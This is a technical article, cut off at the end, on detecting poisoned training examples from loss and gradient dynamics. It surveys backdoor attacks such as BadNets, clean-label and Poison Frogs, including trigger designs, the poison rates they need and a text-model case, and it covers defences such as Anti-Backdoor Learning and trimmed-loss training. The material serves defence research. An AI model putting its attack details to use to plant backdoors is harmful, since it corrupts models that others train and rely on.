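# Detecting poisoned training examples from loss, gradients and forgetting during training

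## Poisoned training data and what can be measured during training

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters a small part of a training set. Someone unaware of the change then trains a machine-learning model on it, and the model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies these attacks by aim. Availability poisoning makes the model worse at everything, targeted poisoning changes its answer on a few chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning makes it misclassify any input that contains a particular pattern.

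Ordinary testing does not reveal a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until the trigger pattern appears in an input. But a defender who runs the training can record how quickly the model learns each example, how strongly the example changes the model's weights, and whether the model later gets it wrong again. Clean and poisoned examples often differ in these measurements.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

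CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, including birds and trucks. Suppose an attacker takes 150 photographs that do not show birds, stamps a black-and-white pattern of 3 by 3 pixels into a corner of each, and changes their labels to "bird". A model trained on the altered dataset learns to associate the pattern with the label "bird". It still classifies ordinary photographs correctly, but it labels a truck as "bird" when the attacker adds the pattern to the photograph. The pattern is called the trigger, the hidden behaviour is the backdoor, and "bird" is the target class.

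Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, introduced this kind of attack. One of their models read stop signs as speed limits whenever a certain sticker was on the sign. Their attacker had a great deal of power, though: he trained the model himself and handed it over. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, showed that a far weaker attacker can succeed, one who knows neither the model nor the rest of the data and can only slip in some examples. About 50 poisoned images, in a face-recognition set of around 600,000, gave an attack success rate above 90%. (The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class.)

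An attack can succeed even when the poison rate, meaning the poisoned share of the training set, is tiny. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) tested six attacks on CIFAR-10 at several poison rates. Four came close to 100% success with 0.5% of the data poisoned, which is 250 images.

### Triggers and labels

A corner patch is the simplest trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys the alternatives. A blended trigger is a second image $t$ mixed faintly into the whole picture $x$, giving $(1-\lambda)x + \lambda t$ with a small $\lambda$. A semantic trigger is a natural-looking object, such as a pair of glasses. A warping trigger, as in *WaNet* (2021), slightly bends the picture's geometry without changing its content. In text, the trigger can be a character, a word or a sentence.

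Many defences depend on every poisoned example containing the same thing, as happens with a fixed patch. Sample-specific triggers remove that regularity. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines them by the condition that any two different images receive different triggers. In its attack, a neural network hides a short string of text in each picture as invisible noise. The noise differs from picture to picture but the string stays the same, so the poisoned images still share something the model can learn, though a defender can't find it by comparing pixels.

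How easily poison can be detected depends on its labels as well as its trigger. The attack on the bird class used dirty-label poison, in this case pictures of trucks and dogs labeled "bird", which a person looking at them would notice. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed that a simple method can also find some of these examples. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to score a training set of 50,000 that contained 100 poisoned ones. About 20 of the 300 images with the least plausible labels, according to the classifier's scores, were poisoned, where chance would give less than one. This works because the classifier was not trained on images containing the trigger. When a model trains on the poison itself, the order usually reverses, and the model fits the backdoored examples first.

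Clean-label poisoning avoids mislabelling by adding the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class, as *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes. When Turner and colleagues simply stamped the corner pattern on correctly labelled pictures, the attack passed 50% success for only one class, even at 25% poisoning. A model can recognise a bird by its beak and wings without relying on the stamp. To fix this, they made the pictures harder to classify before stamping them, either by using an image generator to shift them partway towards another class or by adding small perturbations that mislead classifiers. The pictures still look like birds to a person, but the model can now classify them more easily from the stamp than from the bird's features.

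Most attacks send every triggered input to a single target class. Gu and colleagues also tried a variant that raises each triggered input's label by one, so that class 3 becomes class 4. A detector that looks for one suspicious class can miss this variant.

Targeted poisoning needs no trigger at all. The attacker picks one test input in advance, say a particular photograph $t$, and wants the model to misclassify that input and nothing else. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, start from an innocent picture $b$ of the class they want the model to answer, and compute a poisoned picture

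$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|_2^2 .$$

Here $f$ is the network's internal description of an image just before its final layer. The first term makes $p$ resemble $t$ in that description, and the second keeps $p$ looking like $b$ to a person. When the model learns the correct label of $p$, it tends to give $t$ the same label. In an experiment that retrained only the last layer of a network, one such picture was enough for the attack to succeed in all 1,099 trials. When all layers were trained, the attack needed about 50 pictures and succeeded up to 60% of the time. The attacker doesn't need direct access to the dataset, because a picture left on the web may end up in somebody's training set.

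### What the defender controls and does not know

The defender holds the whole dataset and decides how to train on it. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, call this a home-field advantage. The attacker cannot interfere after delivering the poison, while the defender can train throwaway models, change the training rule, or stop halfway to inspect the results. Many defenders also have a reserved clean set, a small collection of trusted examples. For CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues consider sets of 250 to 2,000 images, which are too few to train an accurate model.

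The defender does not know which examples are poisoned, how many there are, what the trigger looks like, or whether the dataset contains any poison at all. The last of these matters because a rule that always discards the most suspicious 5% of CIFAR-10 throws away 2,500 good images when the dataset is clean. Qi and colleagues also allow for an attacker who can poison up to half the data and may know the model's architecture, the training algorithm and the likely defences. An attack that makes use of knowledge about the defences is called an adaptive attack.

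### What happens in a training step

A classifier with weights $w$ turns an input $x$ into one score $z_k$ for each of $K$ classes, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}} .$$

The label $y$ is a list of $K$ numbers, with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 everywhere else. The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the probabilities fit the label:

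$$\ell(w; x, y) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k \log p_k = -\log p_{\text{label}} .$$

A ten-class model that has learned nothing gives each class a probability of about 0.1, for a loss of 2.3. When the model gives the labelled class a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11, and at 0.99 it is 0.01. The loss compares the prediction with the label in the dataset even if that label is wrong, so a truck labelled "bird" has a low loss when the model predicts "bird".

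The per-example gradient is the vector of derivatives of this loss with respect to every weight,

$$g_t(x,y) = \nabla_w\, \ell(w_t; x, y) .$$

It points in the direction in which the loss on that example rises fastest, so training moves the weights the other way. Stochastic gradient descent does this for a small random batch $S_t$ at a time, with a step size $\eta$ called the learning rate:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{(x,y)\in S_t} g_t(x,y) .$$

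An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. With $N$ examples in batches of $M$, an epoch takes $N/M$ steps, rounded up, so 50,000 images in batches of 128 take 391 steps. Qi and colleagues train their CIFAR-10 models for 200 epochs.

Loss and gradient are closely linked. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, write the per-example gradient as

$$g_t(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - y_k)\, \nabla_w z_k .$$

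As the model fits an example better, the errors $p_k - y_k$ shrink towards zero and the gradient generally shrinks with them, so an example the model already fits well changes the weights little. Paul and colleagues found that, after a few epochs, the length of the error vector, $\|p - y\|_2$, is a reasonable proxy for the length of the gradient and takes much less computation.

At every epoch, then, a defender can log the following for each example:

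| Quantity | What it shows | Size of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | How well the model fits the given label | One number |
| Probability of the labelled class | The same, on a scale from 0 to 1 | One number |
| Right or wrong | Whether the top-scoring class matches the label | One bit |
| Error norm $\lVert p-y\rVert_2$ | Roughly how large the gradient is | One number |
| Gradient norm $\lVert g_t\rVert_2$ | How strongly the example pulls on the weights | One number, after a separate gradient computation |
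| The gradient itself | Which weights it would change, and which way | One number per weight |

The right-or-wrong record also yields forgetting events, the moments at which an example that the model had classified correctly becomes misclassified.

Recording gradients takes far more resources than recording losses. For this reason, *Coresets from Trajectories* (Nagaraj, Ravikumar and Roy, 2025) selects useful training data from losses alone, logging one number per example at each checkpoint. Logging 50,000 images once per epoch for 200 epochs produces 10 million numbers, or about 40 megabytes. ResNet-18, which Qi and colleagues use by default, has 11.2 million weights, so the full gradients of all 50,000 images at one checkpoint fill more than 2 terabytes. Anyone working with gradients at this scale has to store a summary of them. Training records are also noisy. Paul and colleagues averaged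 their scores over ten training runs and found that scores from a single network were worse at identifying important examples.

Many established detectors fully train a model on the suspect data, then examine its internal representations. Activation Clustering, for example, looks for a separate cluster of poisoned examples within a class. These detectors use only each example's final representation, whereas a training record also shows how the model's response to the example changed during training.

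### Scoring a detector

A detector flags some of the training examples as suspect. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of the poisoned examples that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the clean examples that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of the flagged examples that really are poisoned:

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{\text{flagged poison}}{\text{all poison}}, \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{\text{flagged clean}}{\text{all clean}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{flagged poison}}{\text{all flagged}} .$$

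The attack success rate belongs to a model, not to a detector. With $T(x)$ for the input $x$ with the trigger added, it is

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\big[\,\text{model answers the target class on } T(x) \;\big|\; x \text{ is not of the target class}\,\big] .$$

This rate should exclude examples from the target class, because a model labelling a bird "bird" isn't evidence that the attack worked. Defenders can measure the rate on a model trained after the clean-up to find out whether the remaining poison was enough to do harm.

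Papers on detection usually report the true and false positive rates, and the pair can flatter a detector when poison is rare. In one of the tests by Qi and colleagues, 0.3% of CIFAR-10 carried a patch trigger: 150 poisoned images and 49,850 clean ones. SPECTRE, a detector that examines a finished model's representations, reached a true positive rate of 100% with a false positive rate of 2%. That sounds nearly perfect. But 2% of 49,850 is 997, so a detector with those rates flags about 1,147 images, and only 13% of them are poison. With a poison rate of $\rho$,

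$$\text{precision} = \frac{\rho\,\text{TPR}}{\rho\,\text{TPR} + (1-\rho)\,\text{FPR}} .$$

At a poison rate of 10%, the same two rates would give a precision of 85%. On a dataset with no poison, precision is zero for any detector because every image it flags is clean. SPECTRE flagged 7.5% of the images in such a dataset, or 3,750 images.

Whether 13% is bad depends on what the defender wants the flagged examples for. Filtering means removing all the poison and training a fresh model on the rest. Confusion training, a method that leaves mainly the poison learnable, has the same purpose. False alarms do little harm in filtering. After SPECTRE cleaned the patch-poisoned data, the retrained model's accuracy was 93.2%, against 93.8% without any defence, and the attack success rate fell from 100% to 0.8%. Misses are more serious because the remaining poison can be enough for an attack. Qi and colleagues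 count a detector as successful if its true positive rate exceeds 80%, but with 5,000 poisoned images that standard could leave almost 1,000 in place, and Li and colleagues note in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* that some strong attacks work with 50 or 100.

Isolation aims only to find a sample that is mostly poison. Li and colleagues isolate 1% of the training data when 10% is poisoned, so their true positive rate at this stage cannot exceed 10%. They then use the sample to make the model unlearn the link between trigger and target class. A precision of 13% would ruin this step, because most of what the model unlearned would be correct.

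## Why the loss on backdoored examples usually falls first

Li and colleagues based *Anti-Backdoor Learning* on a comparison of the average training loss on clean and poisoned examples. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn and trained a WideResNet-16-1 (a small image classifier) on each poisoned set. With all nine attacks, the loss fell much faster on the poisoned examples than on the clean ones during the first few epochs. With six of them, the loss on the poisoned examples was almost zero after two epochs.

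The three slower attacks were SIG, which lays a faint wave pattern over the whole picture, and FC and LBA, which work on the network's internal description of an image. They also had the lowest success rates: 88.5% for FC, 99.1% for LBA and 99.5% for SIG, with the other six at 99.8% or higher. Li and colleagues conclude that the stronger the attack, the faster the loss on its poison drops. Apart from FC's, though, the success rates are too close together to be much use for ranking the attacks. Their comparison of poison rates is better evidence because nothing else changed. They ran BadNets, the patch attack of Gu and colleagues, at rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and the loss on the poison fell faster at each higher rate.

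They argue that attackers cannot easily avoid this. If a trigger is hard to learn, the backdoor will be weak or will need far more poison, and attackers want to use as little poison as possible.

The curves show averages, which hide a good deal of overlap between poisoned and clean examples. Some poisoned examples keep a high loss, and many clean examples have a low loss after about 20 epochs. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports the same overlap at the end of training, although most of the low-loss examples are still poisoned.

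### A small worked model

The following model is only an illustration, far simpler than any image classifier, but it shows where the speed can come from. It has two classes, the target class with $y=+1$ and another with $y=-1$, and one weight for each feature of the input. An example's margin is $m = y\,(w \cdot x)$, which is positive when the model's answer agrees with the label. The probability of the label and the loss are

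$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad \ell = \log\left(1+e^{-m}\right).$$

All weights start at zero, so every example starts with a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. One gradient step over all $N$ examples changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (1-p_i)\,y_i\,x_i .$$

Let the trigger be a feature with value $a$ in the poisoned examples and zero everywhere else. A share $\rho$ of the examples contains it, always with the label $+1$, so the first step raises its weight by $\eta\rho a/2$. The margin of a triggered example includes this weight multiplied by $a$. The trigger therefore raises the margin of every triggered example by

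$$\Delta m_{\text{trigger}} = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\rho\,a^2 .$$

A larger strength $a$ produces a larger gradient, and each triggered example also multiplies the new weight by $a$.

A clean feature, such as a beak, has value $b$ in a share $q$ of the images. Let $c$ be the share of those images whose label fits the feature, minus the share whose label doesn't. A feature that always fits has $c=1$, and one that fits half the time has $c=0$. For an image whose label fits, the first step raises the margin by

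$$\Delta m_{\text{clean}} = \frac{\eta}{2}\,q\,c\,b^2 .$$

The model quickly learns clean features that are common and consistent. The trigger is rare, but it is perfectly consistent and can be strong.

There is a complication with dirty-label poison. A truck with a trigger and the label "bird" still has wheels, and the model is learning from the clean trucks that wheels mean "not a bird". The poisoned truck's own clean feature lowers its margin, so the net change in the first step is

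$$\Delta m_{\text{poison}} = \frac{\eta}{2}\left(\rho\,a^2 - q\,c\,b^2\right).$$

Suppose there are ten clean features with $b=1$. Each image has one of them, so $q=0.1$, and the label matches that feature nine times in ten, so $c=0.8$. The trigger is twice as strong, with $a=2$, and the learning rate is $\eta=1$. The table shows training until the margin reaches 1, at which point the model gives the label a probability of 73%.

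| Poison rate | First-step change in margin, clean | First-step change in margin, poisoned | Steps to a margin of 1, clean | Steps to a margin of 1, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.040 | +0.060 | about 38 | about 24 |
| 0.2% | +0.040 | −0.036 | about 38 | about 760 |

(The step counts leave out the poison's effect on the weights of the clean features. Including it would help the poison slightly.)

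The model learns the poisoned examples first when they make up 5% of the training data, but last when they make up 0.2%. At 0.2%, the loss on the poisoned examples roughly doubles over the first hundred steps, from 0.69 to 1.38, as the model learns the clean features that contradict their false labels. The loss then falls as the weights of the clean features level off and the trigger's weight keeps growing, eventually outweighing them. The finished model has a backdoor in both cases.

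In the first step, clean and poisoned examples gain equally when $\rho a^2 = 2qcb^2$, which here is a poison rate of 4%. A trigger twice as strong would lower that rate to 1%. These percentages don't carry over to real images, but the dependence on poison rate agrees with what Li and colleagues measured.

In this model, the loss on clean-label poisoned examples falls sooner than the loss on clean examples at any poison rate, because the picture's own features agree with its label and add to the trigger's effect. That advantage largely disappears in the attack by Turner and colleagues, who made the pictures hard to classify before adding the trigger.

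### From the small model to deep networks

A deep network builds its own features as it trains, which can make the trigger's advantage larger. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) analyses a network that develops a detector for the trigger. The detector's contribution to the margin grows in proportion to the poison rate and to the fourth power of the trigger's strength, whereas in the small model it grows with the square of the strength. However, *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) finds that attack success peaks at a finite trigger strength in regularised linear models, and experiments with ResNet-18 show the same pattern. A very strong trigger pushes the loss on the poison into its flat tail, where $1-p$ is close to zero and the weights hardly change. Both papers study the trained model rather than the speed of training, so they support the small model only indirectly.

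Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, apply similar reasoning to the training process. The same trigger produces similar gradients in every poisoned example, and these add up across a batch, while the gradients from varied clean features partly cancel. The researchers also tested whether a simple network is enough to learn the backdoor. They gave a WideResNet-16-1 a second, two-layer branch that ran straight from the input to the classifier, and averaged the outputs of the two branches. Early in training, under five different attacks, the short branch had a higher attack success rate and lower accuracy on clean images than the main network.

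This fits the idea that a backdoor is simpler to learn, but the comparison isn't quite neutral because Zhu and colleagues had built an attention mechanism into the short branch to help it pick out triggers. The separation is also temporary, since the main network eventually learns the backdoor too if nobody intervenes.

*Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (2024) applies the same idea to text, using Fourier analysis to explain why language models learn the backdoor more easily than the real task. The clean mapping from text to label is relatively high-frequency, meaning roughly that small changes to the text often change the correct label. The backdoor mapping is lower-frequency because any text with the trigger gets the same label.

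All of these explanations assume a single target class. In an all-to-all attack, such as the variant that raises every label by one, the trigger appears with every label. The trigger would then be useless as a feature in the small model, because its own consistency would be zero. A network has to recognise the object as well as the trigger to predict the attacker's label. *FLARE* (2024) finds signs of this in maps of the image regions that a network relies on. For BadNets with one target class, the regions were small and centred on the trigger. For the all-to-all and untargeted versions, they were larger than for clean images and lay on the ordinary content of the picture. These backdoors are not simpler than the clean task, so the main reason to expect their loss to fall first does not apply.

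### Backdoor learning curves

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, measure how readily a model learns a backdoor without following its training over time. They train the model with an adjustable weight $\beta$ on the poison:

$$w^\star(\beta) = \arg\min_w \; L(D,w) + \beta\,L(P,w) + \lambda\,\Omega(w).$$

Here $D$ is the clean training data, $P$ is the poison, and $\Omega(w)$ is a regularisation term, such as the sum of the squared weights, that keeps the model simple. With $\beta=0$ the poison has no effect on training, and with $\beta=1$ poisoned and clean examples have equal weight. The backdoor learning curve shows the loss on triggered test inputs as $\beta$ goes from 0 to 1. Each point comes from a separate, fully trained model, so "fast" learning here means that the model learns the backdoor even when $\beta$ is small. Li and colleagues plot the loss against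 the number of epochs instead, but a backdoor that is learned at a small $\beta$ would probably also be learned in few epochs.

The slope of the curve at $\beta=0$ has a formula. At the optimum the total gradient is zero for every value of $\beta$. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\beta$ gives $\nabla L(P) + H\,\frac{dw^\star}{d\beta} = 0$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective. Solving for $\frac{dw^\star}{d\beta}$ and applying the chain rule gives

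$$\left.\frac{dL(P_{\text{test}})}{d\beta}\right|_{\beta=0} = -\,\nabla L(P_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(P),$$

where $P_{\text{test}}$ is the set of triggered test inputs. The curve falls steeply when a weight change that helps with the poisoned training examples also helps with triggered test inputs.

This expression for the slope is a sum of influence functions over all pairs of a poisoned training example and a triggered test input. An influence function estimates how the loss on one test input would change if one training example were given slightly more weight.

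In the small model, the clean data never contains the trigger, so only the regularisation term contributes to $H$ for the trigger's weight. If $\Omega$ is the sum of squared weights, then by the formula the trigger's part of the slope is proportional to $-\rho a^2/\lambda$. As before, this part depends on the poison rate and the squared strength, and stronger regularisation makes the curve flatter.

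Experiments by Cinà and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained logistic, ridge and support-vector classifiers on two-class problems with 1,500 training images each. They had to give each original class its own trigger, because a linear model can't connect one trigger with two different classes. The curves became steeper when they raised the poison share from 1% to 10% and 20%, when they doubled the width of the trigger patch, and when they weakened the regularisation. In flexible classifiers, the loss on clean test images barely changed. Some strongly constrained classifiers stayed accurate on clean images and were little affected by the backdoor.

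The slope is less useful for deep networks, where it gives little indication of which network is more vulnerable. The formula becomes unstable for these networks, so Cinà and colleagues estimated the slope from models trained at two values of $\beta$ and rescaled it so that 1 means the fastest learning. Across ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 models with 5% or 15% poison, every estimate lay between 0.90 and 1.00, even though the attack success rate ranged from 42% to 95%.

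### When the loss on the poison falls more slowly

A broader test of learning speed comes from Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark that implements 20 attacks and 32 defences in one code base. They trained a PreAct-ResNet18, another common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with the BadNets, Blended and SIG attacks, varying the poison rate and, for Blended and SIG, the strength of the trigger. In most cases the loss on the poison fell much faster than the loss on clean data, and it fell faster still with more poison or a stronger trigger. (Their gradient measurements, which they use to explain the pattern, also differ between clean and poisoned examples.)

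BadNets was the exception. In some runs the loss on its poisoned images fell more slowly than the loss on clean images, yet the trained model still had a high attack success rate. Wu and colleagues suspect data augmentation, the routine random shifting, cropping or flipping of training images each time the model sees them. In an earlier version of the paper, they suggest more specifically that these changes cut off the small patch.

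They did not test this separately, but the arithmetic makes it plausible. A common augmentation for CIFAR-10 adds a 4-pixel border and then cuts out a random square of the original size. A 3-by-3 patch right in the corner stays whole in only 25 of the 81 possible crops and disappears completely in 32. In those 32, a truck labelled "bird" has no trigger, so it is an ordinary labelling error and has a high loss. Nobody crops the image at test time, so the backdoor works every time. Li and colleagues used no augmentation when they trained their backdoored models, which could explain why BadNets was one of their fast attacks.

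Lowering the poison rate can also reverse the order. Wu and colleagues applied the isolation step of *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, which uses local gradient ascent to widen the loss gap, to the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues on CIFAR-10. All 500 isolated examples were poison when 10% of the data was poisoned, but none were at 5%. Each class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so a clean-label poison rate of 10% puts the trigger on every picture in the target class. At 5%, half the class has no trigger, and the model has to learn the class's real features as well.

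### Trimmed-loss training and the opposite finding

Three years before *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Shen and Sanghavi (2018) reported in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* that models early in training did better on clean examples than on bad ones. This held for all four kinds of bad data they tested: random labelling errors, systematic labelling errors, unwanted images in the training set of an image generator, and backdoor poison. The backdoor test used CIFAR-10 with 250 watermarked images.

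Their defence follows directly from this. It trains a model for a short time, keeps the share $\alpha$ of the examples with the lowest loss, trains a new model on those, and repeats. Formally it looks for the weights $\theta$ and the subset $S$ that together minimise the trimmed loss,

$$\min_{\theta}\;\min_{S:\,|S|=\lfloor \alpha n\rfloor}\;\sum_{i\in S} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where $n$ is the number of examples. Finding the exact minimum is intractable in general, so the method alternates between choosing the subset and training on it.

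To defend against backdoors, Shen and Sanghavi set $\alpha$ to 0.98 and ran four short training rounds followed by a full one. In four experiments, the attack success rate fell from 96–98% to at most 1.3%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at about 90%. The defence performed poorly when every round was full, presumably because models trained to the end had fitted the poison as well.

Li and colleagues reply that this work tested only simple BadNets attacks. That can't be the whole explanation, because BadNets was one of the six attacks in their own experiment whose loss was almost zero after two epochs. The poison rate is a more likely cause. Shen and Sanghavi's 250 poisoned images make up 0.5% of the training set, compared with 10% in Li and colleagues' main comparison. Li and colleagues' own BadNets curves also fall more slowly at lower rates, and the small model shows the same reversal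 between poison rates of 5% and 0.2%. Differences in the triggers and training settings may also have contributed.

The disagreement matters in practice because trimmed-loss training discards the examples with the highest loss, while *Anti-Backdoor Learning* isolates those with the lowest. If the model learns the poison first, trimming would keep the poison and discard difficult clean images. On a dataset like Shen and Sanghavi's, *Anti-Backdoor Learning* would isolate mostly clean examples, because those would have the lowest early loss. A defender who doesn't know the poison rate can't tell in advance which case applies.

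## Isolating poison by its early loss

Li and colleagues argue that training for a few epochs and then deleting the examples with the lowest loss doesn't work as a defence, even if the model learns poison first, because the losses of clean and poisoned examples overlap. A filter applied early misses the poisoned examples whose loss is still high, and 50 or 100 of these are enough for some attacks to succeed. If the filter is applied later, it also removes many clean images.

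Their own tests indicate how much poison a filter has to catch. They put the BadNets patch on 10% of CIFAR-10, discarded 500 images isolated with the method described below, and retrained a model from scratch. At least 4,500 poisoned images were still in the data, and the attack success rate stayed at 100%. Discarding 10,000 images lowered it to 11%, but at least half of those images were clean.

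Anti-Backdoor Learning avoids this problem because its unlearning step needs only a small, almost pure sample of the poison.

### Local gradient ascent

For the first 20 epochs, the method replaces the usual loss $\ell$ with

$$\ell_{\text{LGA}} = \operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\cdot \ell .$$

While the loss is above the threshold $\gamma$, the sign is $+1$ and training proceeds as usual. Below $\gamma$ the sign is $-1$, and training raises the loss. Li and colleagues call this local gradient ascent. They set $\gamma$ to 0.5, which is the loss when the model gives an example's label a probability of 61%.

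If an example has a loss $\ell$ of 0.2, the model gives its label a probability of 82%. Since $0.2-0.5$ is negative, the example's new loss is $-0.2$. The optimiser can only lower this number, say to $-0.3$, by raising $\ell$ to 0.3. In the two-class model of the previous section, an ordinary gradient step on this example alone (with a learning rate of 1 and an input of length 1) would lower $\ell$ from 0.20 to 0.17. With the sign flipped, the same step raises it to 0.24. Further steps keep raising $\ell$ until it passes 0.5, where ordinary training resumes.

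Clean examples therefore end up hovering around a loss of 0.5. Li and colleagues say that triggered examples escape the threshold because their loss drops so fast. The size of the gradients helps explain how. The rule reverses a gradient without enlarging it, and in the two-class model an example's pull on the weights is proportional to $1-p$. At a loss of 0.5 this is 0.39, so a clean example that slips just below the threshold gets a firm push back up. At a loss of 0.01 it is only 0.01, so a triggered example that has already fallen that far gets about a fortieth of the push. Meanwhile, any poisoned images still above the threshold keep strengthening the trigger, which lowers the loss of the others too.

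This isn't a complete explanation, because even a weak push would eventually raise the triggered examples' loss again. The separation is easier to understand if training compares $\gamma$ with the average loss of a batch. At a poison rate of 10%, if the poisoned images have a loss of 0.02, the batch average reaches 0.5 when the clean images average about 0.55. Until then, training keeps lowering the loss on all images, including the poisoned ones. After that, when the sign flips depends mostly on the clean images' loss, while the poisoned images' loss stays near zero because their gradients are tiny in either direction.

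A high threshold $\gamma$ stops the model from learning the clean task properly, and a low one leaves the two groups too close together. In a test with BadNets, thresholds of 1.0 and 1.5 produced a wider gap than 0.5, but training was less stable at 1.5.

At the end of epoch 20, the method ranks all training examples by loss and isolates the lowest 1%, which is 500 images for CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues also tried doing this at epochs 10, 30 and 40, and the results differed little, though epoch 20 was the best overall. They use no data augmentation before the isolation step, so cropping can't remove a trigger patch in the corner of an image.

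### How pure the isolated sample is

Li and colleagues tested the effect of local gradient ascent by poisoning 10% of three datasets with BadNets, then isolating 1% of each dataset with and without it. The datasets included GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and an ImageNet subset with 12 classes of larger photographs.

| Dataset | Images isolated | Precision without the rule | Precision with $\gamma$ at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 |
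|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 26% | 100% |
| GTSRB | about 390 | 89% | 100% |
| ImageNet subset | about 120 | 21% | 100% |

Picking images at random would give a precision of 10%. After 20 epochs of ordinary training, low loss is a weak sign of poison on two of the three datasets. In CIFAR-10, for example, 130 of the 500 lowest-loss images were poisoned. With the rule, every isolated image was poisoned. The test is favourable because the poison rate is high and the model learns the attack quickly.

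Li and colleagues conclude that the exact value of $\gamma$ doesn't matter much, but in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023) found that it can determine whether the defence works. On CIFAR-10 with 5% BadNets poison, the attack success rate after the full defence was 1.1% with $\gamma=0$ and 100% with each of five values from 0.1 to 0.5. On GTSRB, the defence failed with 0.1 and 0.2 but worked with 0, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, and so can't directly tell which values work.

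Li and colleagues also compared Anti-Backdoor Learning with Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, two detectors that examine a model's internal representations. Both detectors did well against BadNets and Trojan (another attack with a fixed trigger) but poorly against four attacks whose changes cover the whole picture. Anti-Backdoor Learning had the highest precision against all six attacks.

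Isolation is fast, taking about 230 seconds on CIFAR-10, less than a tenth of the roughly 40 minutes that normal training takes, and about 140 seconds on the ImageNet subset.

### Flooding and label smoothing

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues had already used a similar rule for another purpose. In *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* (2020), they proposed flooding, which stops the training loss from falling below a chosen level $b$ in order to reduce overfitting. The flooded loss is

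$$\ell_{\text{flood}} = |\ell - b| + b .$$

Above $b$ this equals $\ell$, and below $b$ it equals $2b-\ell$. Its gradient is therefore $\nabla\ell$ above $b$ and $-\nabla\ell$ below it, the same as in local gradient ascent with $\gamma=b$, so both methods update the weights in the same way even though their loss values differ.

Since the two rules have the same gradients, it makes sense that Li and colleagues got similar results when they isolated poison with flooding at a level of 0.5. Local gradient ascent did slightly better against Blend and against Dynamic, an attack whose trigger varies from image to image, but that difference probably comes from chance or implementation details. BackdoorBench's code offers the two rules as alternatives.

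Label smoothing was much less successful. It replaces the 1 in the label with a smaller number and spreads the rest over the other classes, which discourages extremely confident predictions. Li and colleagues trained with smoothing values of 0.2 and 0.4 and isolated the examples with the highest confidence, but the resulting defence was far weaker against Dynamic, Trojan and Blend. They suspect that clean and poisoned examples had similar confidence. One would expect this, because with ten classes and a smoothing value of 0.4, the usual formula sets the target probability of the labelled class at 0.64 for every example. Training therefore pulls clean and poisoned examples towards the same confidence instead of letting the model become more confident on the poisoned ones.

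### Unlearning with 1% of the data

After isolation, the model trains normally on the whole dataset for 60 epochs to regain its accuracy. During the last 20 epochs, the loss on the isolated images is subtracted from the objective, so training raises it. A few hundred images can be enough because all the poisoned images rely on the same link between trigger and target class, and weakening it on some weakens it on the rest. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.73% to 7.69%, while accuracy on clean images rose slightly, from 83.55% to 84.76%. The most resistant attack, which mixes features of ordinary images instead of adding a pattern, still succeeded 29.81% of the time. With half of the dataset poisoned, the same 1% sample reduced the success rate of BadNets to 4.98%, but with 70% poisoned, Blend and Dynamic still succeeded more than 60% of the time.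 The method also worked at a poison rate of 1%, where none of six attacks succeeded more than 13.4% of the time.

### Splitting the data into clean and suspect pools

Anti-Backdoor Learning chooses its suspects once and can't correct a mistake later. If the sample contains clean images, the model unlearns useful things along with the backdoor. The adaptive splitting method of Gao and colleagues instead sorts the whole dataset again at every epoch. It puts each example into a clean pool $D_C$, whose labels it uses, or a suspect pool $D_P$, whose labels it ignores. The model learns from both pools by minimising

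$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_C}\ell_s(x,y)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{x\in D_P}\ell_u(x).$$

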